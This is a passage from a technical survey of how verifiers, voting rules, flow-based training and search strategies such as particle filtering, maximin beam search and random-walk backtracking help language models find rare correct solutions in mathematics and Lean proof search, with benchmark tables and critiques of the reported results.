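Here the verifier scores the correct trace above the wrong ones, but weighted voting still picks the wrong answer. In the seating puzzle, eleven of the 16 traces give 72, so weighted voting returns 12 only if the correct trace scores more than eleven times as high as the average trace that gives 72. The pessimistic rule requires the correct trace to lead by 0.58, which is demanding but possible.

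More samples help the pessimistic rule but not weighted voting. With 160 traces in the same proportions, ten end in the answer 12 and 110 in 72. Weighted voting still needs a score ratio of eleven to one, but the lead that the pessimistic rule requires falls to 0.21 and keeps shrinking as N grows. With enough samples, a rare correct answer can therefore win under the pessimistic rule if the verifier scores it higher on average and the generator produces it often enough to build up some support.

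Montgomery and colleagues tested the rules on 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, single attempts were correct 51.9% of the time. Best-of-N reached 60.8%, majority voting 66.6%, weighted voting 68.8% and the pessimistic rule 69.1%. The verifier was a small model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and running it added about 2% to the compute used to generate the solutions. *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, an earlier draft of this work with a slightly different penalty, shows how the hybrid can help on a geometry problem. Majority voting chose 115 and best-of-N chose 250, but the pessimistic rule returned the correct answer, 113.

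These gains come from problem sets where the generator solves about half the problems on a typical attempt, so agreement between solutions is a good sign. Agreement is less reliable when the generator is weak, as Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The Majority is not always right*. They applied voting and a discriminative reward model, AceMath-72B, to eight solutions per problem. The table gives their results on the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME.

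| Generator | Single attempt | Majority vote | Best-of-8 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answers | 11.8% | 18.1% | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | 50.9% | 67.9% | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | 74.2% | 81.6% | 80.3% | 85.6% |

For the weakest generator, the reward model closed about 70% of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice, but only 22% when the same generator used long reasoning. On three other competitions, it closed 40% to 59% of the gap for the weakest generator. These results count somewhat against the view that discriminative training makes a verifier especially bad at finding rare correct solutions, since this discriminative verifier had its largest advantage over voting where correct solutions were scarcest.

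The comparison is imperfect, however. Short answers may resemble the reward model's training data more than a long-reasoning model's write-ups do. The 11.8% average may also include many problems that the model never solves, so correct solutions may not have been rare on the problems it sometimes solves.

Weighted voting did badly with this reward model when the generator reasoned at length. On the 2025 HMMT competition, it scored 18.0%, compared with 26.7% for plain voting. The scale of the scores may be the cause. Adding a constant to every score leaves best-of-N unchanged, but in a weighted vote it raises an answer's total by that constant for every trace that reaches the answer, which changes how much popularity counts. A ranking loss does not determine this constant, so weighted voting must set it some other way.

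### Models that read all the candidates

An aggregator is a language model that reads all the candidate solutions and writes its own. It can pick out a correct candidate even when few others reach the same answer, and it could in principle combine correct pieces of several wrong ones.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues trained an aggregator by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3-1.7B and rewarding it for a correct final answer. They called a set of eight candidate solutions hard if the most common answer was wrong. Training on hard sets alone gave 64.2% on the 2024 AIME, barely above the 63.6% of the untrained model with the same instructions. Adding half as many easy sets raised this to 70.7%, compared with 67.9% for majority voting. An aggregator trained only on hard sets gets few rewards and never learns when to choose the most common answer. The gains over voting were largest when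 the most common answer had few votes.

With candidates from the weak short-answer generator, the trained aggregator solved 30.0% of the same problems, and the untrained one solved 28.5%. Most of the improvement over voting therefore came from letting a model read the candidates and try again, rather than from the training. Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning solves 50.9% of these problems without reading any candidates.

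In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) measured this effect directly. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model either read four candidates before answering or solved the problem afresh, with the same limit on output length in both cases.

| Correct candidates | Reads candidates | Solves afresh | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 4 | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One of 4 | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
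| Two or more of 4 | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

The case that matters most here is when only one candidate is correct, and there the aggregator found a correct answer four times as often as voting did. Its lead over a fresh attempt was large but not statistically significant. When every candidate was wrong, reading them hurt performance. Reading solutions to unrelated problems also hurt, so the harm may not come from the wrong arguments. The model also wrote much less when it had candidates to read, about 1,700 tokens on the all-wrong sets compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt.

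If one trace in twenty is correct, a set of four contains no correct trace 81% of the time. When successes are this rare, an aggregator would therefore usually do better to ignore the candidates, but it can't detect these cases with certainty.

In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the long prompt by briefly training a small set of added parameters on the eight candidate traces for each new problem. The model then answers from the problem alone. When all eight candidates were wrong, this method beat every other aggregation method they tried by a wide margin, but it still scored about five points lower than the same base model reasoning at length without candidates. When at most three of the eight candidates were correct, their 4-billion-parameter model beat that baseline by ten points. The evidence that aggregators can produce a right answer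 when every candidate is wrong is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can find one already among the candidates.

Several other systems try to rescue correct minorities:

- *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that when three debating models split two against one, the lone model was right 25.5% of the time. Always siding with the minority would thus be a bad policy, so the system trains a classifier to decide when to overturn the vote.
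- *PoTRE* (2026) found a correct but outvoted answer in 22% to 41% of the cases where one existed.
- *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares candidates at the points where their reasoning diverges. On grade-school problems, it recovered 65% of the correct minorities and kept 97% of the correct majorities. At those rates, overturning votes pays if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities.

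Each of these recovery rates covers only problems with at least one correct candidate, which excludes most of the candidate sets from a generator with a very low success rate.

### Flow objectives for the generator

All the methods so far accept the generator's traces as they are. Flow can also change which traces the generator writes.

Zhu and colleagues train the generator with a loss on whole traces, called trajectory balance. For a trace y on a problem x, its basic form is

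$$L=\left(\ln Z(x)+\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\,r(y)\right)^2$$

where π is the generator in training, π_ref is the original model, β sets the strength of the reward and Z(x) is the total flow for the problem. The loss is zero for every trace when

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(x)}$$

This is also the distribution that Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive as optimal for a generator that maximises reward under a penalty for moving away from the original model. The flow objective and penalised reward maximisation therefore have the same target but approach it differently.

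At this target, correct solutions keep their relative frequencies. If the original model writes one correct method 5% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and β is large, the new frequencies are about 98% and 2%, so the rare method becomes about twenty times as common. A generator trained only to maximise reward can drop the rare method without losing any reward.

Zhu and colleagues' method, FlowRL, makes three changes to the loss. It divides the log-probabilities by the length of the trace, rescales the rewards within each group of eight samples, and reweights traces that came from a slightly older version of the model. Without the reweighting, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

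Liu and colleagues traced FlowRL's instability to the small network that learns Z(x). In one training run, 55 of 421 updates had enormous gradients. Their version, GFlowRL, replaces the network with an average over the group of traces already sampled during training, and it limits the effect of traces that fit the target very badly. The table shows results for the same Qwen model on six mathematical benchmarks. A language model rated the solutions' diversity on a scale from 1 to 5.

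| Training method | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 54.5% | – |
| PPO (maximises reward) | 32.0% | 58.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO (maximises reward) | 32.5% | 57.1% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 67.0% | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 76.9% | 3.93 |

Without the limit on badly fitting traces, GFlowRL averaged 37.0%, so most of its lead over FlowRL comes from that limit, not from the new estimate of Z(x).

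GFlowRL's lead over GRPO may be partly due to a weak baseline. Zeng and colleagues' GRPO-trained version of the same Qwen model scored 74.7% on MATH-500 when Hong and colleagues tested it with the same temperature and top-p that Zhu and colleagues used. The table gives 57.1% for GRPO, and GFlowRL scored 76.9%. The training data and other details differ, but the gap between the two GRPO runs is about as large as the gap between GRPO and GFlowRL.

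GFlowRL's advantage shrinks on larger models. Liu and colleagues report 78.3% for GFlowRL and 75.8% for GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they report 83.4% for GFlowRL after 30 training steps and 82.4% for GRPO after 100. FlowRL did not converge on either model.

These averages measure how often a single attempt succeeds, so they do not show whether flow training preserves rare correct solutions. Coverage is more informative, and both papers report it for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With 16 attempts, GRPO solved 52.3% of the problems, PPO 54.5%, FlowRL 56.3% and GFlowRL 58.1%. GFlowRL led PPO by 3.6 points, almost the same as its 3.5-point lead in single attempts. A method that mainly rescued rare solutions should gain more in coverage than in single attempts. The original model solved 49.5%, so even the reward-maximising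 methods increased coverage on this benchmark.

### Finding the first correct solution

A more basic difficulty with flow training is that the generator has to write a rare correct solution at least once before training can adjust its probability, even though the target distribution specifies what that probability should be. When 0.1% of traces are correct, about 99% of groups of eight contain no correct trace.

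When every sampled solution in a group is wrong, the group contains no information about where a correct one might lie. In GFlowRL, every trace in such a group has the same reward, so the reward cancels out of the loss. The rest of the loss only pulls the traces towards the same ratio of new to old probability. GRPO has the same limitation. The boosted networks of Dall'Antonia and colleagues also must sample a rare reward before they can learn from it.

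Another remedy is to reward partial success. Setlur and colleagues added their progress score to the reward during ordinary reinforcement learning, so that good steps were rewarded even in traces that ended wrongly. They first tried this on an artificial task in which the model had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols from an alphabet of 15. The ordinary reward gave nothing for producing only part of the sequence. With progress rewards, training needed about a tenth as many samples, but only if the helper was neither too weak nor too strong.

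On mathematical problems, the same method made training five to six times more sample-efficient than rewarding final answers alone. Setlur and colleagues also looked at hard problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model trained with progress rewards solved many more of these within 16 or 32 attempts than the model trained on final answers. This is some of the best evidence that changing the reward can help a model find solutions that sampling alone misses, and it comes from a method that maximises reward.

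Progress rewards would not help FlowRL or GFlowRL in their present form. The progress of all the steps in a trace adds up to the helper's chance of success at the end minus its chance at the start. The chance at the end is 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer is right, and the chance at the start is the same for every trace on the problem. Progress rewards therefore add no information to a loss that uses only a trace's total reward. They could make a difference in a loss that compares neighbouring prefixes, as flow conservation does, because each step's progress would count separately.

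## Search rules that keep low-scoring paths alive

Suppose a generator proposes 64 first steps and beam search keeps the eight with the highest scores. Eight wrong steps score 0.9, the only viable step scores 0.8, and the other 55 score 0.3. The viable step ranks ninth, so the search drops it permanently, even though its score is close to the best. A flow score would not remove this cut-off, because the search would still keep only eight steps.

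Several groups have therefore left the verifier alone and changed how the search uses its scores.

### Random draws and single rollouts

The simplest change is the random draw that Yu and colleagues compared with the verifier's top eight. It turns the scores v into probabilities with a softmax:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{v_i/\theta}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\theta}}$$

At a low temperature θ the draw strongly favours high scores, and at a high temperature it is nearly uniform. If the search draws eight different steps in the example, it keeps the viable one 56% of the time at θ = 0.1, 18% at θ = 1 and 13% at θ = 10. A uniform draw would keep it 12.5% of the time.

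A low temperature helps only when the viable step scores just below the cutoff. If it scored 0.3 like most of the others, a draw at θ = 0.1 would keep it less than 1% of the time, while a draw at θ = 10 would keep it 12% of the time.

The single-rollout rule ranks each candidate by r, the verifier's score for one completed solution. It can also mix in the original score v, ranking by λr + (1 − λ)v instead. The table shows how many percentage points more often each version of the two rules kept at least one viable prefix than the plain top eight did. The generator was DeepSeekMath 7B.

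| Rule | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, θ = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, θ = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, θ = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Rollout, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

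Higher temperatures worked better on the harder sets. This suggests that on those sets the verifier often ranked viable prefixes far below the cut, not just in ninth or tenth place.

The random draw requires no extra computation, but these gains apply to single selection steps in searches that otherwise kept the eight highest-scoring paths. Yu and colleagues report no coverage or accuracy for a search that drew at random at every step. Such a search would lose most of the verifier's guidance, which made beam search better than repeated sampling when both returned a single solution.

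Rollouts take a lot of compute. If solutions have ten steps, completing all 64 candidates at every step multiplies the generated text by 5.5. A single rollout also gives little information about a prefix with a low success rate. If the generator succeeds only 5% of the time after "put Ana in any chair", a good verifier should give the completed solution a low score 95% of the time.

### Particle filtering

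Particle filtering also selects at random, but it can select the same prefix more than once. The filter keeps N prefixes, called particles. At each step, the generator extends every particle once and the verifier scores the results. The filter then draws N of them with replacement, with probability proportional to their scores.

A filter with 64 particles generates as many steps per round as a beam search that keeps eight prefixes and extends each eight times. In the opening example, the viable step would get about 2.1 of the 64 new places on average, and each of the eight top-scoring steps would get about 2.4. Beam search would give the viable step no places because it ranks ninth, but would give it eight if it ranked eighth.

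This protection weakens when a few early scores are far too high. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the filter's failures to PRMs that overrate unfinished solutions. Suppose four wrong prefixes score 0.9 each, the viable one scores 0.05, and the other 59 score 0.01 each. On average, resampling then gives the four wrong prefixes about 54 of the 64 places and the viable one 0.75 of a place. After a few such rounds, nearly all the particles descend from the same few openings.

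To detect this, Giannone and colleagues compute the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared selection probabilities. It equals N if all particles have the same chance and 1 if one particle takes everything. In the example it is 5.5 out of 64. During the first half of a solution, whenever the effective sample size falls below N/2, their entropic version raises each score s to a power β, where

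$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\max\!\left(1,\ \frac{N}{\text{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{H}\right)\right)$$

Here ESS is the effective sample size, t is the current step and H is the maximum number of steps. The new odds are flatter when the particles are more concentrated, and this effect fades as the solution progresses. One tenth of the way through, the four overrated prefixes would get about six places instead of 54, and the viable prefix would get 1.1 places on average instead of 0.75. The remaining 57 places would go to the other 59 wrong prefixes, so drawing from strongly flattened odds is close to using no verifier.

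The pseudocode also changes how places are filled, from independent draws in plain particle filtering to evenly spaced draws in the entropic version. Even spacing guarantees a place to any prefix whose expected number of places is at least one. In the example, even without flattening, evenly spaced draws would keep the viable prefix 75% of the time, compared with 53% for independent draws. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, some of the entropic filter's advantage may come from the spacing.

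An optional look-ahead samples one more step from each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by the verifier's score for that step, and discards the step. This helps when an error becomes visible one step later, but it can hurt a prefix that the generator rarely continues correctly, because the sampled step is usually wrong.

On the easier benchmarks, Giannone and colleagues used random sets of 128 problems, so one problem is worth 0.8 percentage points. The verifier was the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which also chose the final solution. On MATH-500, the entropic filter raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 60.2% to 66.4%, or eight problems, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 70.3% to 71.1%, or one problem. The gain was much smaller for the larger model, and the gains on two harder sets were only one to three problems, yet Giannone and colleagues write that the advantage over plain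 filtering grows with harder problems and larger models.

The next table gives percent accuracy on the AIME competition, averaged over five runs and over filters with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles. Each exam has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| Generator and exam | Best-of-N | Particle filter | Entropic filter | Entropic with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
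| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

The entropic filter beat the plain one in six of the eight rows, mostly by less than one problem. The two largest gains need checking, because the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 exam and Qwen3-1.7B on the 2024 exam are identical at all five particle counts (20%, 23%, 23%, 26% and 33%), although both the model and the exam differ. One set of results may be a copying error.

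The entropic filter did best when solutions could be long. With a limit of 12,000 tokens per solution, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.9% on the 2025 exam using the entropic filter, 26.6% using plain filtering, and 28.8% using best-of-N. With a 4,000-token limit, the entropic filter scored 18.9%, slightly below plain filtering's 20.0%. Plain filtering tended to settle on short solutions. On one problem about a rotated parabola, it reached a wrong answer in about 3,200 tokens, while the entropic filter reached the correct one in about 5,400.

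The entropic filter produces longer solutions, which take more time to generate. With 32 particles and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it took 37% longer than the plain filter and 2.3 times as long as best-of-32. With 16 particles, however, it took about as long as best-of-32 and solved 20% of the 2024 exam, compared with 10% for best-of-32.

A particle filter cannot recover a prefix once it has dropped every copy. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives simple conditions under which particle filtering has provable guarantees and identifies a fundamental limit that all particle filtering methods face.

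### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan, whose theorems bound how often noisy scores mislead a search, keep beam search but charge it for choosing similar prefixes. If eight near-copies contain the same mistake, the verifier may overrate all eight. Their rule selects the set S of m prefixes that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i\;-\;B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}}$$

The first term is the total score, which is all that ordinary beam search uses. K_ij measures the similarity of two prefixes on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the angle between the verifier's internal representations of them. B sets the size of the penalty.

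The square root comes from a worst-case argument. Joo and Klabjan assume that the verifier's error varies smoothly, so similar prefixes get similar errors, and that B limits the overall size of the error function. They prove that the penalty then equals the largest possible error in the set's total score. The rule is called maximin because it chooses the set whose true total is highest in the worst case.

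In the opening example, suppose the eight top-scoring steps have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the viable step. The similarities within the eight add up to 58.4, which has a square root of 7.64. Replacing one of the eight with the viable step lowers the root to 6.97. The swap lowers the score by 0.1 and the penalty by 0.67B, so it is worthwhile if B is above 0.15. Joo and Klabjan prove a slightly stricter general condition, which would guarantee the swap here if 0.61B > 0.1.

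If the viable step were as similar to the eight as they are to one another, the swap would not keep it. The penalty also helps an unusual wrong step as much as an unusual right one.

Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM called Skywork. The searches kept a quarter of their 16 or 64 candidates at each step. The table gives some of the results in percent. "PRM beam" is the ordinary rule.

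| Generator, candidates | MATH-500: best-of-N | MATH-500: PRM beam | MATH-500: maximin | AIME 2024: best-of-N | AIME 2024: PRM beam | AIME 2024: maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Phi, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Phi, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons, which also covered GSM8K and AIME 2025. It never did worse than best-of-N. The selection added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 candidates.

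Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over PRM beam search, but these figures do not match the published scores. Averaging the relative gains over the four benchmarks gives 28% for Qwen with 16 candidates and 3% with 64, and 26% and 9% for Phi. Most of the larger figures come from a few AIME problems. For example, Qwen's rise from 8.9% to 16.7% is a relative gain of 88%, but only about two more problems out of 30. Over all 16 comparisons, the average gain is about 2 percentage points over PRM beam search and 1.4 over best-of-N.

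Further tests on 100 MATH problems suggest that the choice of similarity measure matters. With the angle-based measure, maximin search solved 79 problems and ordinary PRM beam search solved 76. With distances that also depended on the length of the representation vectors, maximin solved only 74. Fixed values of B from 0.03 to 1 gave between 71 and 78 solved problems, so Joo and Klabjan set B at each step based on how much the verifier's scores vary within a solution.

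In Joo and Klabjan's noise test, the strongest noise lowered maximin search's accuracy by only 5.4%, about a third of the loss for PRM beam search. Noise that strong would mask the differences between scores that range from 0 to 1, so maximin search seems to do little harm when scores are unreliable. Correct solutions were common in this test, so it is weak evidence about problems where they are rare.

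### Backtracking by random walk

Beam search, particle filtering and maximin search all discard prefixes for good. The VGB algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues can go back. It treats the possible solutions as a tree and moves through it one step at a time, either forward to a longer prefix or back to the previous one. From a prefix s, it chooses among these moves with the following weights:

$$\text{forward to }s':\ \ \pi(s'\mid s)\,V(s')\qquad\qquad \text{back}:\ \ V(s)$$

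π is the generator's probability for the next step, and V is the verifier's score. At every turn, the walk also stays where it is with probability 1/2, which the proof requires.

When the walk moves, its chance of going back depends on how the current prefix's score compares with the average score of its continuations. If the two are equal, as they are for exact values, the chance is 50%. If the prefix scores 0.6 but its continuations average 0.2, the chance rises to 75%, so the walk tends to leave an overrated prefix. If the prefix scores 0.1 and its continuations average 0.4, the chance falls to 20%.

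The backward moves also keep errors in intermediate scores from changing which finished traces the walk favours, though these errors still affect how long the walk takes. In the long run, the walk crosses each link in the tree in proportion to the generator's probability of reaching the longer prefix times that prefix's score. A finished trace has only one link, so the time spent there depends on its own probability and score.

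The main guarantee assumes that the walk uses the exact reward of each finished trace and that every intermediate score is within a factor κ of the true value. After roughly H²κ⁴ moves, where H is the number of steps in a solution, the walk is at a finished trace with probability at least 1/(8κH). Conditional on the walk being at a finished trace, the distribution of traces can be made as close to the target as desired with only slightly more moves. Because most runs may end at an unfinished prefix, a naive implementation needs on the order of H³ moves per solution. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a small change reduces this to H².

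This prevents errors from building up as they do in a sampler that only moves forward, but it requires much more computation when the scores are poor. For a 20-step solution, H²κ⁴ is 6,400 if scores are within a factor of two and 4 million if they are within a factor of ten. Tenfold errors are easy to make when success rates are low. If the verifier gives a viable prefix a score of exactly zero, the guarantee fails because the walk never enters that prefix.

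A second theorem requires the errors to be small only on average and does not need exact final rewards, which a solver of ordinary mathematics problems lacks, but its guarantee is much weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, a trace drawn from the target distribution is at most 48Hκ²/δ times rarer in the walk's output than in the target distribution. With 20 steps (H = 20), κ = 2 and δ = 10%, that factor is 38,400.

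Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on artificial and text-generation tasks:

- In the a, b, c example, now with a trained verifier, VGB's output was closer to the target distribution than that of the forward-only sampler, and its advantage grew with the length of the strings.
- In a parity task where the verifier learns useful scores at only some positions, VGB found correct strings in less time.
- A small language model had to complete sequences of brackets from an opening made only of round brackets, which were rare in its training data. No setting of the comparison methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety with the same number of generator queries.
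- When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better (an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2). The results for data types and variety were about equal.
- In sentences that had to avoid the letter e, VGB produced more coherent text according to GPT-4o-mini, without any trained verifier.

The bracket task comes closest to a case of rare success, since the model had to complete an unfamiliar opening. The practical version of VGB stops at the first finished trace instead of after a fixed number of moves, which can bias the output. Rohatgi and colleagues say that most of the benefits required extra computation.

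### What happens to the ninth prefix

The rules treat the viable step with a score of 0.8 very differently.

| Rule | Fate of the viable step ranked ninth | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Top eight | Dropped | – |
| Random draw of eight | Survives 13% to 56% of the time, depending on temperature | None |
| Particle filter, 64 particles | Gets about 2 of the next 64 places | 1.7 times the running time of best-of-N, or 2.3 times for the entropic version (measured with 32 particles) |
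| Maximin search | Survives if it differs enough from the other eight | 0.27% more running time |
| VGB | Remains reachable throughout | Moves grow at least with the square of the solution's length |

All the trained verifiers in these tests were discriminative. Yu et al. and Rohatgi et al. trained theirs by regression, and the Qwen and Skywork PRMs also output scores directly. When the same scores give better results under a different selection rule, some of the original failure must come from the search, not the training objective.

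The maximin search experiment provides the cleanest evidence because it kept the generator, the verifier and the number of candidates the same. Maximin search beat PRM beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points on MATH-500. On the same benchmark, Hong and colleagues gained 0.8 points by replacing pointwise regression with flow. The two experiments used different models, and Hong and colleagues did not use beam search, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, they give little reason to expect more from a new training objective than from a better search rule.

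However, these gains do not rule out the discriminative objective as a cause, because keeping low-scoring paths can compensate for scores distorted by training as well as for random noise. Yu and colleagues' results do not show whether their verifier scored viable prefixes too low or merely picked eight nearly identical prefixes. The remedy depends on which happened, because a similarity penalty does not help a viable prefix that resembles the incorrect ones it competes with.

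Keeping a viable prefix also does not guarantee a correct final answer, because the system must still pick one of the remaining solutions. The AIME tests of both particle filtering and maximin search required this choice.

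## Formal proof search: rare successes with an exact final check

With formal proofs, a system no longer has to guess which finished solution is correct. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a user writes a theorem as an exact statement and proves it with commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of goals still to prove. When no goals remain, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the finished proof. If someone stated the seating puzzle in Lean with the answer 72, no sequence of tactics would produce a proof that the kernel accepts.

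Because the final check is exact, a prover can stop at the first proof that passes, and it needs a learned score only to decide where to search next. The serious error is therefore a low score for a viable path, which is what Hong and colleagues worry about. A high score for a dead end only wastes time, as in Phua and colleagues' logic puzzles.

Successes can also be very rare. *LEAP* (2026) introduces 60 olympiad-level problems that experts wrote out in Lean. With 128 attempts per problem, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro proved six of the 30 easier problems and one of the 30 harder ones.

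### Whether a proof exists, or how long it is

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) used a language model that proposed tactics and scored each open goal. They compared two targets for the score. One was whether the search would prove the goal. The other was the length of the proof, sorted into 11 bins. The shortest proofs counted as 1, proofs of more than 20 tactics as 0.1, and unproved goals as 0.

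The length target combines how long a goal's proof is with how likely the goal is to have one. A goal that certainly has a 25-tactic proof gets 0.1, and so does a goal with a 10% chance of a very short proof and a 90% chance of none.

The table gives the percentage of theorems proved, for theorems from Lean's mathematical library and for competition problems from a benchmark called miniF2F.

| Score that guides the search | Library, 1 attempt | Library, 8 attempts | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 8 attempts |
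|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own probabilities | 46.7 | 57.5 | 28.4 | 33.6 |
| Whether the goal has a proof | 55.6 | 65.9 | 28.3 | 34.7 |
| Length of the proof | 56.3 | 66.3 | 28.5 | 35.5 |

The two targets always differ by less than one point. The gain over the first row is much larger on library theorems, but it is hard to attribute to the score because the models in the lower rows had also trained on new proofs that the first model found. The gain almost disappears on competition problems, and Polu and colleagues conclude that a score learned from library proofs transfers poorly to such problems.

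The negative examples were goals that a successful search had visited but not proved. Some of these goals do have proofs, so their negative labels are wrong, like false zeros in rollout labels.

Best-first search always extends the open goal with the highest score, so it did little to ensure that low-scoring goals were explored. Variety came from sampling eight tactics per goal and from repeated attempts. Retraining helped more in finding rare proofs. Polu and colleagues used expert iteration, in which the model trains on the proofs it has found and then searches again. They tested it on artificial inequalities at seven difficulty levels, with 800 statements per level. The first successes came from the easier statements. At the hardest level, expert iteration proved six statements, while repeated search without retraining proved none.

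### A partial reward for unfinished proofs

In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied flow training to a small tactic generator. They could have used the result of Lean's proof check as the reward, but they worried that it "may be too sparse" and would penalize promising attempts that reached the search limit.

They gave a complete proof a reward of 1 and an attempt that ended in a Lean error a reward below one three-millionth. That ratio is far larger than Hong and colleagues' factor of 100, so failed attempts add almost nothing to the flow. An unfinished attempt without errors got a partial reward, based on how likely the original generator was to write its tactics. This partial reward favours familiar tactics over tactics that make progress, so an unusual step towards a rare proof would receive little reward.

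Ho and colleagues trained on 1,000 theorems with known proofs of at most three tactics, and tested on 20 others. Each search had a 30-second time limit.

| Training | Theorems proved out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Supervised, on the known proofs | 9 |
| Flow, partial reward, with replay of earlier attempts | 9 |
| Flow, partial reward, new attempts only | 8 |
| Flow, right-or-wrong reward, new attempts only | 9 |

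Neither flow training nor the partial reward shows any benefit here over ordinary supervised training. The figures for all the trained models are also biased upward, because each is the best of many checks on the same 20 theorems.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare success. Every training batch included the known proof alongside five sampled attempts, so the model never had to find a first success. The partial reward also rarely applied during the first half of training, when the model seldom wrote tactics that Lean could run.

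In a side experiment, Ho and colleagues trained separate reward models, either on correct examples alone or on pairs of good and bad tactics. With one prompt format, accuracy was 86.6% for training on correct examples alone and 87.3% for training on pairs. With another, it was 87.9% and 86.4%. The better method depended on the prompt format, so these results are weak evidence for or against a ranking loss.

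### AlphaProof learns its value from successes

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof's network, which proposes tactics and predicts a value for each proof state. The value is minus the number of tactics left on the longest branch. A state with three independent goals that need 2, 3 and 8 more tactics has a value of −8.

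AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains only on verified proofs and disproofs. Its value function therefore estimates how long a proof will be if the search finds one, not how likely the search is to find one. Suppose the generator proves one state 1% of the time, in 5 tactics, and another state 50% of the time, in 15 tactics. A verifier trained on success rates should score them 0.01 and 0.5. AlphaProof's targets are −5 and −15, so the state that is rarely proved scores higher.

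This target protects rare paths in the way Hong and colleagues want, without summing over continuations. The network is still discriminative, since it outputs probabilities for a range of possible values, but it protects rare paths because its training data leaves out failures. With no examples of dead ends with low values in that data, a dead end that looks like the first state would also score about −5. AlphaProof can tolerate such mistakes because Lean rejects every invalid proof.

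During the search, AlphaProof picks the tactic a with the highest

$$\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

The first term turns the value V into a number that is larger for shorter proofs. The second is an exploration bonus that depends on the generator's probability π for the tactic, softened by a temperature τ, and on the visit counts N. The factor c(s) grows slowly as the search revisits the state. A tactic's bonus grows while the search tries other tactics, so a low value delays a tactic but doesn't rule it out.

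The right tactic may also be missing from the first sample, so AlphaProof samples more tactics from the generator at states it visits often. This rule is called progressive sampling.

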